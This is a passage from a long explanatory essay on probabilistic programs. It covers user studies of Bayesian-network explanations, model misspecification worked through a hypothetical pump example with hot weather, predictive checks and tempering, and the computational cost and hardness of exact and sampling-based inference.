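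The project also tested whether people learn from each other's networks. Participants drew a network, saw others that their teammates had supposedly drawn, and revised their own. The revised networks were better, with a Δ of 0.5 to 1.3 depending on the measure. But the experimenters had selected the "teammates'" networks from those of earlier participants, so a real group might offer worse examples.

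### Percentages, counts and animations

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage are usually cited for the idea of stating such problems as counts of cases instead of percentages. Of 10,000 pumps, 200 would have a faulty bearing, and about 130 of those would show both an alarm and a high temperature. About 52 of the 9,800 sound pumps would also show both. So 130 of the 182 pumps with both readings would be faulty, which is the same 71% as before. A reader can follow this without knowing Bayes' rule.

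Controls in the BARD group trial could learn this method and a second pen-and-paper technique in optional online seminars after the first problem. The teams still scored far higher than the controls on the next two problems. The trial had no group that used percentages alone, so it did not test counts against percentages. *Individuals vs. BARD* describes the pen-and-paper methods as sufficient for the test problems but too unwieldy for more complex ones. Each additional yes-or-no latent variable doubles the number of groups of pumps to count, so ten variables require 1,024 groups.

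Animation is another way to avoid percentages. *A Bayesian Cognition Approach* (2019) compares how people interpret data with what Bayesian inference would predict. People's answers differed from the prediction considerably more when the dataset was very large, even after averaging over many people. Their answers came closer to the prediction when they saw hypothetical outcome plots, animated charts that show one possible outcome after another. These charts suit probabilistic programs because a sampling engine already produces draws, and each can be a frame. For the pump, about seven frames in ten would show a faulty bearing. However, the comparison was with charts that gave no information about error, so it doesn't show whether animation is better than stating the counts.

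An operator may need a reason as well as a probability. In an experiment on how people work with a model, Papantonis found that explanations gave people insights that measures of uncertainty did not, and he recommends combining the two. The operator would then see the 0.71 along with the reason a hot pump makes a broken sensor less likely.

### Reading an explanation in words

In *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2025) recruited 124 people online, most of whom had little experience with Bayesian networks, and gave them a short introduction followed by a five-question quiz. More than 80% knew that evidence can change probabilities against the direction of the arrows, but only 65% could pick the example of a node from four options.

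Each participant then saw one of two insurance cases. In the first, a car has anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the medical costs of the accident are about $10,000. These facts raise the network's probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8% to 55.3%. Participants rated this prediction, then read an explanation that traced the evidence through the network along two paths. One path begins with the brakes, which suggest a mild accident, and the medical costs, which suggest a severe one.

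Most participants agreed that the explanation was clear, helped them understand the prediction and increased their trust. Babakov and colleagues conclude that it significantly improved understanding, but their design cannot show this. They asked different questions before and after the explanation, had no comparison group, and measured only participants' opinions of the explanation. They excluded 25 people who scored below four out of five on the quiz and 11 others who were too fast or gave unusable answers. The ratings therefore come from 88 people who already understood the basics, whereas an explanation for the public would also have to work for people who don't.

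The written comments are more informative than the ratings. Several people noticed that the text and the diagram seemed to disagree. In the text, the evidence along one path "weakly" raised the probability of severe damage, while the diagram showed the large increase from all the evidence together. Others asked why "no damage" was the most likely outcome in the network at the start, and where the network's cost figures came from. These questions are similar to the technician's question about the pump's fault rate, so at least some lay readers can identify an assumption worth disputing. But the answers were not in the explanation, which traced the effects of the evidence and left out where the starting probabilities came from.

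Many participants also considered the written text the most important part and wanted better diagrams to go with it, but this combination may not be what helps them most. In an experiment that Taka and colleagues cite, people solved Bayesian problems better with text alone or a picture alone than with both.

### Which audiences the evidence covers

Before their own experiment, Babakov and colleagues knew of only two published studies that had tested explanations of Bayesian networks on people. One involved 16 medical experts. The other tried two methods of explanation on 25 people from computer science and engineering, who found the newer method more helpful.

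| Audience | What these studies tested | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Modeller | Novices answer questions better when software helps them build a small network | Professionals find mistakes in their own programs more easily |
| Domain expert | Sixteen medical experts evaluated one method of explanation | Experts can find a false assumption in a model of their field |
| Person affected | Members of the public rated explanations of an invented insurance case | People with something at stake can use an explanation to contest a decision |

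The experiments on modellers are the strongest because they scored answers and had control groups, but the BARD problems stated the necessary probabilities, whereas a real modeller has to find them. Taka and colleagues suggest that interactive charts could help domain experts who make decisions in health care and finance, but their experiment tested neither field. The difference between experimental and real conditions is greatest for the people affected by decisions. Babakov and colleagues acknowledge that people might respond differently if they had to rely on a prediction in a situation with serious consequences. Someone fighting a refused insurance claim, unlike a paid participant, also has a reason to look for weaknesses.

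### From small networks to long programs

Participants in these experiments looked at charts, drew networks or read short texts. None read a probabilistic program, so the results do not directly test the claim that people can understand a system's assumptions by reading its code. Taka and colleagues point out that readers can see at a glance from the code which variables are related and by what formula, but may need mathematics to work out the direction of an effect. In the pump program, it is easy to see that a fault makes a high temperature more likely. But if a variable enters through several formulas across a long program, the reader has to combine them to work out its effect.

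Large models are a problem for the charts too. The largest model in the Glasgow experiment has ten random variables, and participants saw only the few each question needed. A complete grid for ten variables has 45 pairs, and one for a hundred has 4,950. Someone has to choose which charts to show the reader, and may leave out the one with the mistake. Lipton noted that size is a problem even for linear models, and Sankaran cites Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) on the same point.

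No one in the experiments was asked to find a mistake in a model, either, although this is the main reason to make one readable. The best-known evidence that people can find such mistakes is a case that Sankaran recounts. A team trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and found that it assigned a lower risk to people with asthma. Fewer of these patients had died because doctors had treated them more aggressively. The model was readable enough for the team to remove the association before any hospital used it. But its developers were examining it closely, and one success does not show how often people miss such errors. A direct test would be to give engineers a program of several hundred lines with one false assumption, and count how many find it with and without the tools described here.

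## Readable models that are wrong

An engineer could check every number in the pump program against the maintenance records, find no error, and still get the wrong decision from it. A hot day can both warm the casing and set off the vibration sensor, but the program has no variable for the weather. This kind of mismatch between a program's assumptions and the process that produced the data is called misspecification.

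### A hot day

Suppose that one day in ten is hot, and that heat makes both false signals more likely but has no effect on a faulty pump or a broken sensor. The owner can include this by rewriting the lines for `p_alarm` and `p_hot`:

```
heat      = sample(flip(0.1))
p_false   = 0.255 if heat else 0.005
p_alarm   = 0.5 if broken else (0.95 if fault else p_false)
p_hot     = 0.7 if fault else (0.82 if heat else 0.02)
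```

Over a whole year, each signal has the same false-positive rate as before:

high temperature: 0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.10

alarm from a working sensor: 0.1 × 0.255 + 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.03

Both original figures were therefore right. But the false signals now tend to occur on the same days, so a sound pump shows both signals together more often.

| Weather | Probability | Alarm, sound bearing | High temperature, sound bearing | Product |
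|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.1 | 0.267 | 0.82 | 0.02191 |
| normal | 0.9 | 0.030 | 0.02 | 0.00054 |

The alarm column averages over working and broken sensors. The products add up to 0.02245, compared with 0.0535 × 0.1 = 0.00535 in the original program. A faulty pump shows both signals with probability 0.9275 × 0.7 = 0.649 in either program. The probability of a fault is now

0.02 × 0.649 / (0.02 × 0.649 + 0.98 × 0.02245) = 0.37

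instead of 0.71. Keeping the pump running has an expected cost of 18.6, which is less than the 20 for stopping it, so the decision flips.

The original program in effect multiplied the likelihood ratios of the two readings, 17.3 and 7. But an alarm on a fault-free pump now makes a hot day more likely, so 42% of such pumps also have a high temperature, up from 10%. After an alarm, the likelihood ratio of a high temperature is only 0.7 / 0.42, or about 1.7. An operator who looked outside could do much better than either program, because the probability of a fault is 0.06 if the day is hot and 0.96 if it isn't.

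The false assumption is that the two readings are independent once the state of the bearing is fixed. The original code implies this by leaving out any other variable that affects both readings, so a reader who checks the code line by line will find no line that states the assumption.

Whether this makes the original program wrong depends on its use. In *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models*, Nott, Drovandi and Frazier (2023) call a model misspecified if the analyst is unwilling to act as if it were correct. They compare a correct model to a clock that keeps good enough time for its owner's purposes. Given only the alarm, both pump programs give a fault probability of 0.26, so the original is good enough for an operator without a thermometer.

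### What more data does

More data does not necessarily correct the error. Suppose the owner makes the fault rate a latent variable with a flat prior, and has the original program learn it from the readings of many pumps without anyone opening a bearing. The real pumps behave as the hot-weather program describes, with a fault rate of 2%. The original program cannot reproduce the pattern of readings with any fault rate, so it remains wrong whatever rate it learns.

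The posterior then settles on the least bad value. The usual measure of badness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(θ) = average over real pumps of log( p_true(y) / p(y | θ) )

Here θ is the fault rate and y is the pair of readings on one pump. The divergence is zero if the program predicts the readings with exactly the right probabilities, and positive otherwise. Berk first studied where the posterior concentrates when the model is wrong in 1966, according to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017). *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) shows that it concentrates near the values of θ with the smallest divergence.

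For the pump, that setting is a fault rate of 3.8%, nearly twice the true one. The posterior's standard deviation falls from about 0.75 percentage points after 1,000 pumps to about 0.075 after 100,000, by which point the posterior gives the true rate almost no probability. With the learned rate, the program computes a 0.83 probability of a fault in the operator's pump, even further from the correct 0.37 than the original 0.71.

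The confidence grows because Bayes' rule only compares the program's settings with one another. More pumps provide more evidence for 3.8% over 2%, but the calculation never tests whether 3.8% predicts the readings well.

Statisticians have found the same pattern in less artificial settings. An editorial on evolutionary trees, *Introduction. Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution*, describes how an analysis choosing between nearly equally wrong trees can give one of them stronger support as the data grow. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) shows a related failure in ordinary linear regression. The model wrongly assumed equal noise in all observations, and the posterior moved towards more and more complicated models as the sample size increased.

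Misspecification can also give the posterior the wrong width. In a simulation in *Bayesian Estimation and Comparison of Conditional Moment Models* (2021), the 90% intervals of a misspecified model contained the target value 86% of the time with 250 observations and 80% of the time with 1,000. For a correct model, the rate stayed close to 90%. The simulation had only 100 repetitions, so the drop from 86% to 80% could be chance, but the gap between 80% and 90% probably isn't.

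### Comparing predictions with data

In *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), Andrew Gelman and nine co-authors describe a cycle of building, fitting, checking and revising models. They regard hopelessly wrong models as unavoidable steps towards useful ones, so their checks are meant to expose bad models quickly.

A prior predictive check simulates data from the program before anyone fits it, to see whether the assumptions together imply something absurd. In one example, a regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome from up to 15 yes-or-no inputs, with a weak prior on each coefficient. With 15 inputs, the simulated outcomes in a dataset tend to be nearly all "yes" or nearly all "no". Someone reading the priors one at a time would not notice this.

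A posterior predictive check simulates data from the fitted program and compares them with the real data. The same comparison works for the original pump program with its numbers fixed:

| Out of 1,000 pumps | Original program predicts | Real pumps show, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 71 | 71 |
| High temperature | 112 | 112 |
| Both | 18 | 35 |

The program passes a check on either signal alone but fails a check on both together, because 35 is about four standard deviations above 18. *Bayesian Workflow* gives no general rule for choosing what to compare, but recommends checks likely to fail if the model would mislead people on the questions they care about most. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026), which studies programs written by language models, proves that enough simulations will detect an error that shows up in the chosen statistic. Someone still has to choose the statistic,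 and an engineer who thinks to count both signals together is already close to thinking of the weather.

A failed check also doesn't show which assumption is wrong, as *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) points out. The owner could make the program predict 35 pumps with both signals by raising the fault rate to 4.6%. That would be the wrong repair, but the owner would find out only by also checking the number of alarms, which the program would then predict to be 94 instead of 71.

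Some model errors don't affect the decision. *Bayesian Workflow* describes a survey in Bangladesh that asked people with arsenic in their wells whether they would switch to a neighbour's. One model predicted badly for 10 to 15 respondents whose wells had very high arsenic levels but who did not want to switch. The analysts did not correct this because models that fitted better led to the same recommendations.

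Posterior predictive checks are too lenient because they test the model on the same data used to fit it. *Bayesian model selection and misspecification testing in imaging inverse problems* (2025) explains that holding back part of the data for the test reduces this bias. The paper on workflow concedes that "all workflows have holes", and that a wrong model flexible enough to reproduce every observation will pass a predictive check undetected.

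Tests of the inference engine can't replace checks of the model against real data, because they use data that the program itself generates. In an analysis of horsefly evolution, *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods* found good calibration for every parameter, but a predictive check showed that the assumed model of the tree was slightly wrong.

Misspecification can also make the inference engine less accurate. *BayesFlow 2* (2026) notes that a converged MCMC sampler still returns the posterior of the assumed model, however poor that model is. Amortised inference trains a neural network on simulated data to propose posteriors, and if the real data look unlike the simulations, the output may not be the posterior of any model. Paul Bürkner, who works on BayesFlow, discussed this problem in *Amortized Inference & GPUs for Stan* (2026), an episode of the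 podcast Learning Bayesian Statistics. His group uses a second network to summarise each dataset and treats an unusual summary as a warning.

The most direct way to check the pump program is to open the bearings and look for faults. Of the 35 pumps with both signals, the program predicts that about 25 have a fault, but mechanics would find about 13. This check can be done without knowing what the program is missing, but it requires outcomes, which a bank doesn't have for the applicants it refused.

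### Varying the numbers and comparing programs

Sensitivity analysis reruns a program with different assumptions to see whether the conclusion changes. It can vary only what the author wrote down or thought of adding, so its result for the original pump program is falsely reassuring. Any one of the seven probabilities would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 3.5 to reverse the decision, but hot weather reverses it even when all seven are correct on average.

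Once someone has written the hot-weather program, data from 1,000 pumps would typically favour it over the original by tens of thousands to one. With data from only the operator's pump, and equal prior confidence in the two programs, the hot-weather program gets 66% of the weight because it makes this pair of readings about twice as probable as the original does. The weighted average probability of a fault is then 0.49, so an operator who doesn't know which program is right should stop the pump.

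Averaging does not help if all the candidate models omit the same cause. In *Statistical Workflow*, Gelman, Vehtari and McElreath (2025) therefore do not assume they have listed every possible model, and they generally avoid assigning probabilities to models. They prefer stacking, which weights models by their predictions. Another approach is to consider more models. *Supporting Bayesian modelling workflows with iterative filtering for multiverse analysis* (2024) starts from many candidates and narrows them down in steps.

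The 2020 paper has grown into a textbook, and Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2026) provide its code and data in *Bayesian Workflow book*. The announcement *Reviews of our Bayesian Workflow book* (2026) lists changes that include more prior predictive checking, and experiments that simulate data from one model and fit another to them. The fault rate of 3.8% comes from an experiment of this kind. Such experiments show how a particular omission would change the answer, which a check on real data cannot do, but someone has to think of the omission first.

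### Discounting the evidence

Other remedies keep the wrong model and limit the damage. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, so that the data count for less:

tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* proposes SafeBayes, a method that learns the exponent η from the data, and reports encouraging results on its regression problem. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) compares several ways to choose η.

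In the pump example, the combined likelihood ratio for a fault is 121. Raising it to the power 0.7 lowers the probability of a fault after both readings to the correct 0.37. But the same exponent lowers the probability after the alarm alone to 0.13, which should be 0.26, because tempering weakens all the evidence and the original program overstates only the combination. Tempering also doesn't correct the learned fault rate. With thousands of pumps and a flat prior, the posterior is wider but still centred on 3.8%.

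Nott and colleagues review methods that target the faulty part more precisely. A restricted likelihood replaces the data with a summary that the model can reproduce. If the owner fits the fault rate only to the number of alarms, the estimate converges to the correct 2%, because the original program gets that count right. Modular inference divides a model into parts and stops the doubtful ones from influencing the trusted ones. For example, the owner could estimate the fault rate only from bearings that mechanics have opened. Both methods correct the fault rate, but the program would still give 0.71 for a pump with both readings. They also require the owner to know which part of the model to distrust.

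### The cost of asking experts

An engineer who has worked through several summers might know about the heat, but someone still has to get that knowledge into the program, a process statisticians call elicitation. *Bayesian Workflow* notes that elicitation takes substantial effort, which is one reason people often start from a template with standard priors and add real prior information only when something goes wrong. The 2026 book relies more on informative priors. According to its announcement, prior information is often worth about as much as the data from an experiment. If so, skipping elicitation wastes a lot of information. But stronger priors also do more harm when the expert is mistaken.

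Adding weather to the pump program raises the number of probabilities from seven to ten, and the new ones are harder to supply. An engineer may know how often sensors give false alarms, but not how often they do so on hot days. *Bayesian Workflow* suggests asking experts about things they can observe, and using simulations to connect their answers to the model. The owner could tell the engineer that the program expects about 5 of every 1,000 healthy pumps to show both signals. With heat included, the figure is about 22. An engineer who remembers many such false alarms could object that 5 is too low without reading any code, and would probably mention the weather if asked why.

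### Names that promise too much

In the program that learned a fault rate of 3.8%, the variable `fault` no longer measures only faults. Because no bearings were opened for inspection, the program estimates the rate mainly from how often an alarm and a high temperature occur together, and hot days also cause them to occur together. The variable's name still suggests a bearing fault, and an owner who ordered spare parts based on the estimate would buy almost twice as many as necessary.

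Variable names can also suggest more than the data support, even when the model is correct. *Bayesian Workflow* simulates measurements that are the sum of two declining curves, a problem that arises in pharmacology. When one curve declines twenty times as fast as the other, 1,000 measurements are enough to recover both rates. When it declines only twice as fast, a single curve fits almost equally well. The sum and the single curve then differ by at most about 2% over the range of the data, while each measurement has an error of about 20%. Adding a prior makes the computation stable, but much of the answer then comes from the prior. A programmer could name the two rates `absorption` and `elimination`, and the output would list an estimate for each, even though the data hardly distinguish them.

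The risk is greater for variables that nobody can observe even in principle. Gelman and colleagues mention educational tests, where a score stands for a hypothesized underlying ability. They warn that when each person has their own latent variable, the data typically don't identify these variables well and the prior cannot be neglected. A rejected applicant who reads `ability = 0.3` may take it for a measurement. Comparing the posterior with the prior would show how much the estimate depends on that applicant's own data.

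### Disputing and repairing an assumption

The usual reply is that people can at least dispute and repair an explicit assumption. Election forecasting offers a real case with the same structure as the hot day. In 2016, a model that Gelman and others had adapted failed in certain swing states. They attributed this partly to errors in the polls and partly to the model's poor treatment of how votes in different states shift together. They could name both faulty assumptions, and they changed them for the 2020 election.

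The revised model also needed correction. A few weeks after its release, it gave Joe Biden a 99% chance of winning the national vote, which its makers thought too high. They found bugs in the code, strengthened the correlations between states, and got 98%. They admit that they might never have looked again if the first number had not bothered them. The written assumptions made the repair possible, but the team found the problem because they knew enough about elections to see that the output was implausible. A reader without that knowledge could have studied the same code and accepted the 99%.

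A classifier may avoid the pump program's mistake. If a firm trains one on readings and the actual condition of opened bearings, it will learn that about 37% of pumps with both signals are faulty, even if nobody has thought of the weather. This is a serious advantage of the less readable system. But the 37% figure is correct only while the climate stays the same. If hot days become twice as common, the correct figure falls to 23%. As with a change in the cost of a breakdown, the firm then needs new data to correct the classifier, but can correct the program by changing one number.

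## Why inference becomes expensive

Adding the weather to the pump program corrected its answer but doubled the table of possible histories from four rows to eight. Most repairs to a model add variables, which enlarges the table. A plant with 100 pumps, each with a bearing and a sensor, either of which may be faulty, has 4¹⁰⁰ possible histories, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. No computer can list them all, even though the program needs only a loop over the pumps to describe them.

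The amount of computation inference needs affects transparency because it can make exact answers impractical, leaving only approximations, whose errors are harder to check. Model authors may also be tempted to leave out variables, such as the weather, to reduce the computation.

### What the hardness results prove

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating the answer to a guaranteed accuracy is too. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a fast general method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

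A short program shows where the difficulty comes from:

```
puzzle = sample(flip(0.5))
x      = [sample(flip(0.5)) for i in 1..n]
ok     = formula(x) if puzzle else all(x)
observe(flip(1.0 if ok else 0.0), true)
return puzzle
```

Here `formula` is any logical condition on the n values, and `all(x)` is true only if every value is true. If k combinations of values satisfy the formula, the posterior probability of `puzzle` is k / (k + 1), which is zero if the formula has no solution and at least 0.5 if it has one. Deciding whether a solution exists is the best-known NP-hard problem, and an engine guaranteed to come within 0.2 of the correct probability would solve it.

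So, if the common belief is right, no engine, whether a sampler or an amortised neural network, can be both fast and reliably accurate on every program. Individual programs can still be easy, such as the pump example, whose table has only four rows. The difficulty also comes from the evidence. Without the `observe` line, we could estimate the probability of `puzzle` to within about 0.01 by running the program 10,000 times.

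Some hard cases arise in practice. *On the computability of conditional probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) mentions one from cryptography, which relies on functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Many websites use such a function to scramble passwords before storing them. A program that draws a random password and scrambles it takes two lines, but conditioning it on a stored value would crack the password. If the scrambling is secure, inference fails for nearly every password.

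### Posteriors that no algorithm can compute

Ackerman and colleagues also prove a stronger limit. They construct random quantities that a program can generate to any number of digits, but no algorithm can compute their posterior, however long it runs. *An Application of Computable Distributions to the Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* (2018) writes their example as a short probabilistic program. Roughly, the program draws a whole number n, then a number x whose digits depend on how many steps the nth possible computer program takes before it stops. Producing a thousand digits of x only requires simulating the nth program for about a thousand steps. But inferring n from x would require knowing which programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

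The result rules out an engine that can condition any program on any observation, but the exceptions cover most practical models. Ackerman and colleagues show that, under suitable assumptions, the posterior is computable when the variables are discrete, when the data have a computable density, or when the measurement contains independent noise with a smooth, bounded density. Real instruments have noise, which the shaft program models as an error of 0.1 mm. In most PPLs, `observe` requires a distribution, which supplies the density. To observe that two continuous quantities are exactly equal, a modeller usually has to allow a small error.

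A computable posterior may still take far too long to compute. The posterior for the 100 pumps is computable because one could in principle list all the histories.

### Structure that makes models tractable

Many real models avoid the worst case because each variable directly affects only a few others. For the 100 pumps, the work depends on how they affect one another:

| How the pumps affect one another | Products to compute |
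|---|---|
| Not at all | 100 × 4 = 400 |
| Only through shared weather, hot or normal | 2 × 100 × 4 = 800 |
| In a row, each pump affected by the one before | 99 × 16 ≈ 1,600 |
| In a 10 × 10 grid, each affected by the pumps to its left and above | at most 100 × 4¹¹ ≈ 420 million |
| Each affected by all the earlier pumps | about 4¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

When the pumps are in a row, the engine adds up the four states of the first pump for each state of the second, keeps the four totals, and moves on. In the grid, it has to keep a total for every combination of states of the last ten pumps. Treewidth measures this bottleneck. It is one less than the largest number of variables the engine must handle together when it adds them up in the best order. The amount of computation grows exponentially with treewidth, but only linearly with the number of variables if treewidth is fixed.

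A loop that refers to `pump[i-1]` corresponds to the third row of the table, and one that refers to `pump[1..i-1]` corresponds to the last. Someone may understand both programs completely and still not realise that a computer can calculate the exact posterior for only one of them.

Better software helps with moderately coupled models. *Probabilistic Inference in the Era of Tensor Networks and Differential Programming* (2024) reports a library that performs exact inference 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than several established solvers. For one type of query, a GPU (a graphics processor, which applies the same operation to thousands of numbers at once) made the library up to 100 times faster again on large enough problems. But a millionfold speed-up would widen the largest feasible grid by only about ten pumps, because 4¹⁰ is about a million.

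Another helpful structure is conjugacy, in which the posterior belongs to the same family of distributions as the prior. Suppose the owner starts with a flat prior on the fault rate, opens 1,000 bearings and finds 20 faulty. The posterior is a beta distribution with a mean of 21 / 1,002, or about 2.1%. The engine needs only the two counts, however many bearings there are. If the owner has only the alarms as evidence, the formula no longer applies.

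The sum-product expressions that SPPL builds are probabilistic circuits. If the parts of each product share no variables, and the parts of each sum cover the same variables, a single pass through the circuit gives the exact probability of the evidence. For pumps that share only the weather, the circuit is a sum of two products with 100 factors each. The pass takes time proportional to the circuit's size, but some models have no small circuit.

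### How sampling costs grow

The original pump program reproduces both readings in one run out of 55. Suppose the pump has six more instruments, and the program reproduces each of their readings one time in ten, independently of everything else. Rejection sampling then keeps one run in 55 million, so getting 18 useful runs takes about a billion attempts instead of 1,000.

These six readings contain no information about the bearing, so the posterior hasn't changed. Likelihood weighting is unaffected, because every run's weight shrinks by the same factor. Its cost depends instead on how far the posterior is from the distribution that the engine draws from. Statisticians call all such weighting methods importance sampling. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that, in a fairly general setting, the number of runs needed is roughly e^D, where

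D = average over the posterior of log( posterior / proposal )

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, now between the posterior and the proposal. For the pump, D is 2.41 when the engine draws from the program itself, so it needs about 11 runs. If one program contains several independent pumps that all show both readings, their divergences add up and the numbers of runs multiply:

| Pumps | Histories to list | Rejection: attempts per useful run | Weighted runs, drawn from the program | Weighted runs, drawing a fault half the time |
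|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 55 | 11 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1 million | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 22 |
| 100 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 8 × 10¹⁷³ | 4 × 10¹⁰⁴ | 3 × 10¹³ |

The weighted figures are rough, and a reliable answer for ten pumps could take hundreds of times as many runs drawn from the program. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) refines the theory for rare events into a simple necessary and sufficient condition. Even with rough figures, it is clear that a better proposal makes ten pumps easy, but that the number of runs needed still grows exponentially and 100 pumps remain infeasible. An engine could treat these pumps one at a time because they are independent, but not if they were coupled.

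Sampling can require few runs even when there are many possible histories. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider paths from one corner of a square grid to the opposite corner that only go up or right. A grid 100 steps wide has about 9 × 10⁵⁸ such paths, nearly as many as the pumps have histories. The target is a uniformly random path. A sampler that picks each direction by flipping a coin is close enough to this target that the number of runs needed grows only with the square root of the width. For the 100-step grid, e^D is about 4.

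They also caution that the variance of the weighted runs, which people often use to judge precision, is an unreliable test of whether there are enough runs. Of 1,000 runs of the ten-pump program, probably none has more than three faulty bearings, although about seven of these pumps should be faulty. Because the sample contains no runs with about seven faults, its variance doesn't show that they are missing.

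### Chains in many dimensions

MCMC can avoid exponential growth because each step starts from the previous history instead of drawing a new one from scratch. Theorists usually study how much computation it needs on an idealised target, in which all d latent variables are continuous, independent and identically distributed.

| Sampler | Steps per nearly independent draw | Total computation | Increase when d goes from 100 to 10,000 |
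|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, which ignores the slope | d | d² | 10,000 times |
| Langevin, which takes one step guided by the slope | d^(1/3) | d^(4/3) | 460 times |
| Hamiltonian, which follows the slope for many steps | d^(1/4) | d^(5/4) | 320 times |

*Optimal tuning of the Hybrid Monte-Carlo Algorithm* (2010) gives the step counts, and *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (2012) gives the total computation for the random-walk and Hamiltonian samplers. According to *Sampling the Funnel* (2026), the samplers work best on such targets when they accept about 23% of proposals for random-walk, 57% for Langevin and 65% for Hamiltonian. The variance of the standard Langevin sampler's proposals shrinks as d^(−1/3). In *Optimal scaling of MCMC algorithms*, Dobson, Sanz-Serna and Zygalakis (2026) improve on this by constructing Langevin-like proposals whose variance shrinks as d^(−μ), where μ can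 be as small as one likes.

These rates probably make the samplers look more efficient than they are in practice. They assume independent variables, which don't need a joint sampler, while coupled variables can form shapes that are hard to sample, like the funnel in the eight-schools model. The rates also leave out the time a chain takes to reach the region of high probability.

### Removing variables before sampling

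Another way to reduce the computation is to integrate out most of the latent variables and sample only the rest. CmdStan 2.39, released in May (Stan, 2026), does this for models whose latent variables have a joint normal prior. A typical example has one variable for the fault tendency at each of 100 sites, and two parameters for how much the sites vary and how similar neighbouring sites are. For given values of the two parameters, the software finds the peak of the posterior over the 100 variables and replaces that posterior with a normal distribution of the same peak and curvature. This Laplace approximation can be integrated with a formula, so the sampler handles two variables instead of 102.

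The release announcement gives no timings and warns that the approximation may not work well for an arbitrary likelihood. Experiments with similar methods have had mixed results. *Automatic Laplace Collapsed Sampling* (2026) analyses counts of events in 100 cells of a map. The computation took 33 seconds with the Laplace approximation and 35 minutes when another method, nested sampling, handled all 102 variables. The approximation was accurate because each cell had about 100 events, enough to make the posterior nearly normal.

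*A Unified and Computationally Efficient Non-Gaussian Statistical Modeling Framework* (2026) reports that combining a Laplace approximation with HMC slowed inference on a model with heavy-tailed noise. The combination took nearly 360 seconds, while plain Stan took 37.7, because the software had to recompute a large table of curvatures at every small step. The approximation also missed the heavy tails entirely. Plain Stan's results were no better, since its chains disagreed badly, with an R-hat of up to 2.11. An inspector who sees this approximation in a program should ask how close to normal the posterior is, particularly if the decision depends on rare events.

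### Large datasets and graphics processors

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo usually evaluates the likelihood of every observation at every small step. A model with a million pump records needs 20 billion evaluations for 1,000 draws at 20 steps per draw. GPUs suit this work because they can evaluate many observations and run many chains at the same time.

In *Running Markov Chain Monte Carlo on Modern Hardware and Software*, Sountsov, Carroll and Hoffman (2024) measured the gain from using a GPU on a regression with 1,000 credit records and 24 features. They ran 64 chains of 1,000 draws each. HMC took 27.0 seconds on a 28-core processor and 2.4 seconds on a GPU, and the effective sample size per second rose from 894 to 10,017. For NUTS, a version of HMC that sets each path's length automatically, it rose from 295 to 3,731. They call the benchmark "not realistic" because they tuned HMC by hand and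 did not count the tuning time. The advantage would also be smaller with fewer chains. Speed-ups of 11 to 13 times are useful, but they would let rejection sampling handle only one more reading with probability 0.1 in the same time.

Chains grouped together on a GPU also have to run in lockstep. If one chain needs two small steps and another needs one, the GPU computes two for both and discards the extra result. NUTS wastes computation this way because its paths vary in length.

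Moving to a GPU can introduce an error that nobody would find by reading the model. GPUs are fastest with single-precision numbers, which have 24 binary digits of accuracy. Sountsov and colleagues explain that once the logarithm of the total probability exceeds about 16.8 million in size, the rounding error can reach 1 or more. MCMC compares two such logarithms to decide whether to accept a change, and an error of 1 alters the ratio of the probabilities by a factor of 2.7. The chain can then get stuck in a history whose probability was rounded up. Each pump's pair of readings contributes about −0.6 on average, so the problem would appear at around 28 million pumps. Programmers can avoid it by computing the difference for each pump before adding them up.

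A readable language can run about as fast as specialised code. *Probabilistic Programming with Vectorized Programmable Inference* (Becker, Huot and colleagues, 2026) presents GenJAX, a PPL built on JAX, a numerical library that runs on GPUs. Inferring a coin's bias from 50 flips took 0.106 milliseconds in GenJAX, 0.105 in handwritten JAX code and 0.151 in NumPyro, a relative of Pyro that also uses JAX. The problem is tiny, but the result suggests that named variables and traces add little running time.

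Users of these systems still have to mark which parts of a program can run in parallel. *Optimising Density Computations in Probabilistic Programs via Automatic Loop Vectorisation* (2025) presents a method that does this automatically for loops in Pyro. Compared with running the loops in sequence, the method used about 1/29 as much GPU memory on one model, but 1.4 times as much on another.

Stan has moved to GPUs more slowly. Its developers added GPU support for 32 more distributions and observed speed-ups of 2 to 50 times for individual distributions (Stan, 2021). A whole analysis may gain less. Stan developer Steve Bronder explained on Learning Bayesian Statistics that only the log density calculation runs on the GPU, and that every transfer of data to and from it takes time. The team wants to run the entire algorithm on the GPU.

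Better inference code can help as much as better hardware. Becker and colleagues used laser measurements of a robot's distance to the walls to track it on a known map. Two SMC strategies with 200 candidate positions took 51 and 135 milliseconds. A third strategy first compared a grid of positions with the measurements, then proposed candidates near the best match. With five candidates, it took 2.4 milliseconds and was more accurate.

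### Many peaks

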